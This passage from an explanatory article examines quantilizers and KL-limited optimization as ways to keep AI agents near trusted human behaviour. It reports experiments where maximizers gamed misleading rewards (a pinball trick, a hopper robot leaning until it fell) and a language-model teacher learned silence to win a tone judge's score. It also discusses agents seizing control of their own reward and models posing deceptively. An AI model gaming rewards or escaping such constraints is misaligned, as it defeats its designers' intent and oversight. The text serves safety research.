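| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

At *q* = 0.5 the agent avoids the mediocre second answer and rarely gives the third. By *q* = 0.05 it does worse than if it had imitated the base model. The average score keeps rising as *q* falls, so someone who saw only the scores would not know when to stop lowering *q*.

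The gains from a smaller *q* also diminish. If the value estimates under the base distribution follow a normal distribution, the best tenth of plans averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best thousandth averages 3.37. Reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore less than doubles the estimated gain but raises the limit on hidden cost a hundredfold.

The best *q* depends on how much hidden harm the trusted source's own plans cause on average. If the average is 0.01 standard deviations, the best guaranteed result comes from a *q* of about 0.03. If it is 0.1, the best *q* is about 0.2, and if it is 1, the agent can guarantee little more than it could by imitating the source. But the designer has left this harm out of the estimates, often because nobody knows how to measure it, so there may be no good basis for choosing *q*.

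*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for moderate optimization. Unless the designers can specify an astronomical amount of detail about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes their imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe. With modest detail, an agent can still improve on present performance if its capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". Its agent is kept near a starting distribution by a soft constraint rather than a quantilizer's fixed cap, but the designer still has to decide how strongly the agent should optimize.

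According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. For instance, a person's usual plans might have large effects in the distant future that depend on tiny details. The agent would then pick out the best tenth of plans mainly by those effects, even if it couldn't predict them well. Taylor suggested a version with "targeted impact", which would have to keep its impact low only in a restricted domain.

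### Many choices in a row

The guarantee applies to a single choice. Suppose a person takes a risky step on one day in ten. If the days are independent, the chance that the person takes it on 20 days in a row is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day and rates this step highest will take it every day. Each choice makes the step ten times as likely as it is for the person, which the guarantee allows, but over 20 days these factors multiply, so the agent can do something a person would practically never do.

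The agent could instead choose once from complete 20-day plans. The limit of ten would then apply to the whole period, so the worst case would be ten times as likely as it would be for the person. But the agent would gain much less from its value estimates, since a factor of ten spread evenly over 20 days is only about 1.12 a day.

An intermediate solution is available if the hidden cost adds up over the situations that the agent passes through. The designer can then require the agent to spend no more than 1/*q* times as much time in any situation as the trusted source would. The proof for single plans still works when time spent replaces probability. When there are finitely many situations and the agent knows how its actions lead from one to another, linear programming can find the best policy under this limit. But assuming that the cost adds up excludes costs that arise only from a combination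 of situations, such as a series of small trades that together cause a crash.

Training can compound the factor too. A commenter on the blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested, as another option, repeatedly training a model on its own better outputs so that its typical output improves, but did not know whether this would be safer. If each round keeps the best tenth, five rounds can make an output 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

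### When the hidden effects can be good

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers a value estimate that can leave out benefits as well as costs. True performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they did not. The agent learns from a person's demonstrations, and all that is known about the implicit reward is that it averages at least −*k* over them. Carey compares what maximizing, imitating and quantilizing can guarantee under these conditions.

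| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *c* | Quantilizer | Its average explicit reward − *k*/*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*/*q* |
| Never below −*c*, but with no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator | Highest explicit reward − *c*, or average for the demonstrations − *k* |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator | Average for the demonstrations − *k* |

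Taylor's original theorem is the first row with *c* = 0. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.1, the agent can then lose at most 10 on average through hidden effects. With *c* = 10, it can lose 100. This happens if nine-tenths of the demonstrations each had a hidden benefit of 10, while those in the tenth with the highest explicit reward each had a hidden cost of 100. The hidden effects would average −1 across all the demonstrations, as the designers believed, but a quantilizer would choose only from the harmful tenth. Without an upper limit on the hidden benefits, they could offset a loss of any size in that average.

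In the running example, the implicit reward is the true value minus the estimate, so it can't exceed 1 unit. When long shots make up 1% of the base distribution, Carey's formula gives a guaranteed average of about 80 units, and the agent actually averages 89.8. When all plans are equally likely, the formula gives about −21, which is useless because every plan is worth at least 1.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent received a misleading reward. Neural networks learned to imitate the recorded attempts with the highest rewards, for values of *q* down to 0.01.

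| Task | Recorded attempts | Reward the agent received | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car to the finish (Mountain Car) | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop (Hopper) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with *q* = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
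| Play pinball without a certain trick | 380 | Game score | Used the trick, trapping the ball between bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers on all three tasks. This is good evidence that imitating successful attempts is better than maximizing a bad reward. But plain imitation also outperformed the maximizers, and the quantilizers clearly improved on plain imitation on only one task.

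Pinball was also the only task to which the theorem applied, because its implicit reward was a penalty for the trick and could never be positive. Carey points out that the agents had only a sample from the base distribution and learned only an approximation of its best part. With *q* = 0.01, they would have about 38 attempts to imitate for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball. The pinball quantilizers did not consistently score higher in the game as *q* fell, so they seem not to have learned what made the best attempts successful.

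Carey adds that researchers working on planning with learned models independently arrived at quantilization in 2017. In their case, the misleading reward was the performance the model predicted for a plan.

### Building a quantilizer by sampling

A designer usually can't list every plan with its probability, but can sample plans from a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model to continue a text in which a good person describes how they intend to do a task. The designer can then choose among the model's plans by best-of-*n* sampling, as in the earlier experiments with language models.

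If all the plans are laid along a line from worst to best, each taking up a length equal to its base probability, then drawing a plan means picking a random point on the line. A quantilizer picks a random point in the best fraction *q* of the line. Best-of-*n* picks *n* random points from the whole line and takes the one closest to the good end, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes.

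*BOND* (2024), which trains a language model to reproduce the results of best-of-*n* without drawing all the samples, gives the exact probability of each choice. Let *F*(*a*) be the chance that a single draw scores no better than plan *a*, and *G*(*a*) the chance that it scores strictly worse:

P(*a*) = *D*(*a*) × *F*(*a*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup> × Σ (*G*(*a*)/*F*(*a*))<sup>*i* − 1</sup>, summed over *i* from 1 to *n*

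Neither *F*(*a*) nor the ratio can exceed 1, so the sum is at most *n* and no plan becomes more than *n* times as likely as before. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on hidden costs as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The factor of *n* also follows more simply from the fact that a plan can be chosen only if it appears in at least one of the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its base probability.

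This second argument works for any way of choosing among the *n* candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) chooses at random, with an adjustable preference for high scores, so the same limit applies. As *n* grows, the result approaches the policy with the best trade-off between score and KL divergence, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Yu and colleagues' penalty for unusual answers also fits the limit, because it changes how the candidates are ranked but not how often they turn up.

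Best-of-10 gains less than a quantilizer does under the same limit. It chooses a plan from the best tenth only 65% of the time, and for normally distributed estimates its average gain is 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer. A designer who wants a true quantilizer can draw 1,000 plans and pick at random from the best 100, but this takes a hundred times as many samples.

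In the running example with 1% long shots, best-of-10 also takes a long shot about 0.25% of the time, while best-of-10,000 does so 92% of the time. Best-of-*n* becomes more likely to take a long shot as the number of samples grows, just as a maximizer does as the list gets longer.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizers are unlikely to help much. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans amounts to only about ten bits of selection, which the post suggests a larger model could provide more easily. Stronger selection also moves the plans further from what makes the base distribution trustworthy. The model might write as a biologist more brilliant than any now alive, or as a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant only to be safer than other kinds of AI when the training data really is safe and the task doesn't need much selection,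 not to make generative models safer. The commenter was more worried about unsafe training data than about the statistical trade-off.

That worry seems justified, because the limit on a plan's probability is a multiple of its probability in the base distribution. If one in 10,000 of the model's plans would be disastrous, best-of-100 could choose a disastrous plan up to 1% of the time. If the model instead imitates one careful person very accurately, the quantilizer's value estimates will hardly matter. When the model assigns a 99% probability to one action, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will take that action at least 90% of the time.

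### A learned imitator in an unfamiliar situation

A model of a trusted person might do things that the person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents that maximize a reward under a limit on their KL divergence from a learned imitator. The imitator is trained on a finite number of the person's actions, so in a new situation it has to assign some probability to actions that the person would never take. The agent can choose those actions and stay close to the imitator, even though its KL divergence from the person may be infinite.

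Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior, the same one that AIXI uses, to predict what the person will do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Construct a second hypothesis, under which the person behaves in the same way until the event happens and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
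3. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, which has to describe the event, the reward and a search for such a policy. If this takes Δ extra bits, its prior weight is at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of the first.
4. Everything seen so far fits both hypotheses equally well, so the evidence cannot change this ratio.

When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns the reward-maximizing policy a probability of roughly 2<sup>−Δ</sup> or more. An agent can switch to that policy by adding about Δ bits of KL divergence, and following it afterward adds almost none. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, since the agent might get it by seizing control of its own reward.

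More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, it includes more of the simplest events, so the simplest event not yet seen takes a little longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

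A quantilizer's limit is tighter for a single choice. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/*q*), or 2.3 nats for *q* = 0.1. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the dangerous policy a probability of about one in a million, and the quantilizer would choose it at most ten times as often, or about once in 100,000 choices. But this guarantee is relative to the imitator, not the person it imitates, and the factors of ten multiply over separate choices.

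Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent earned a reward when a second model judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats. A quantilizer would need a *q* of about 1 in 22,000 to diverge by 10 nats in one choice, and about 1 in 485 million to diverge by 20. With *q* = 0.1, it could reach 20 nats in nine choices.

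With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the second model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After those, the original model also gave silence a high probability, so continuing used little more. The agent also learned to leave out blank lines, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it only partly managed this.

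| Comparison | Share of pairs in which the first teacher was judged better |
|---|---|
| 10 nats against the original model | 15% |
| 20 nats against the original model | 11% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% |

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made these judgements. Longer conversations with the same total allowance contained silence at least as often, so the agent had not just used a brief lapse in the restraint. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour.

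The experiment confirms that a small allowance can be enough for a lasting switch to simple behaviour that people would not show, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The silence was simple for reasons other than earning a high reward, and it was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Solomonoff imitator, although Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem that persists under ideal reasoning may also appear as models improve.

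The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of sufficiently plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

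The inequality would also work for a quantilizer. If the agent never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it never makes it more than 1/*q* times as likely as the person does. Actions the person would never take would have zero probability. The agent would often need help at first, but less over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models. However, where a mistake could be catastrophic, they hesitate to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of what the person would do.
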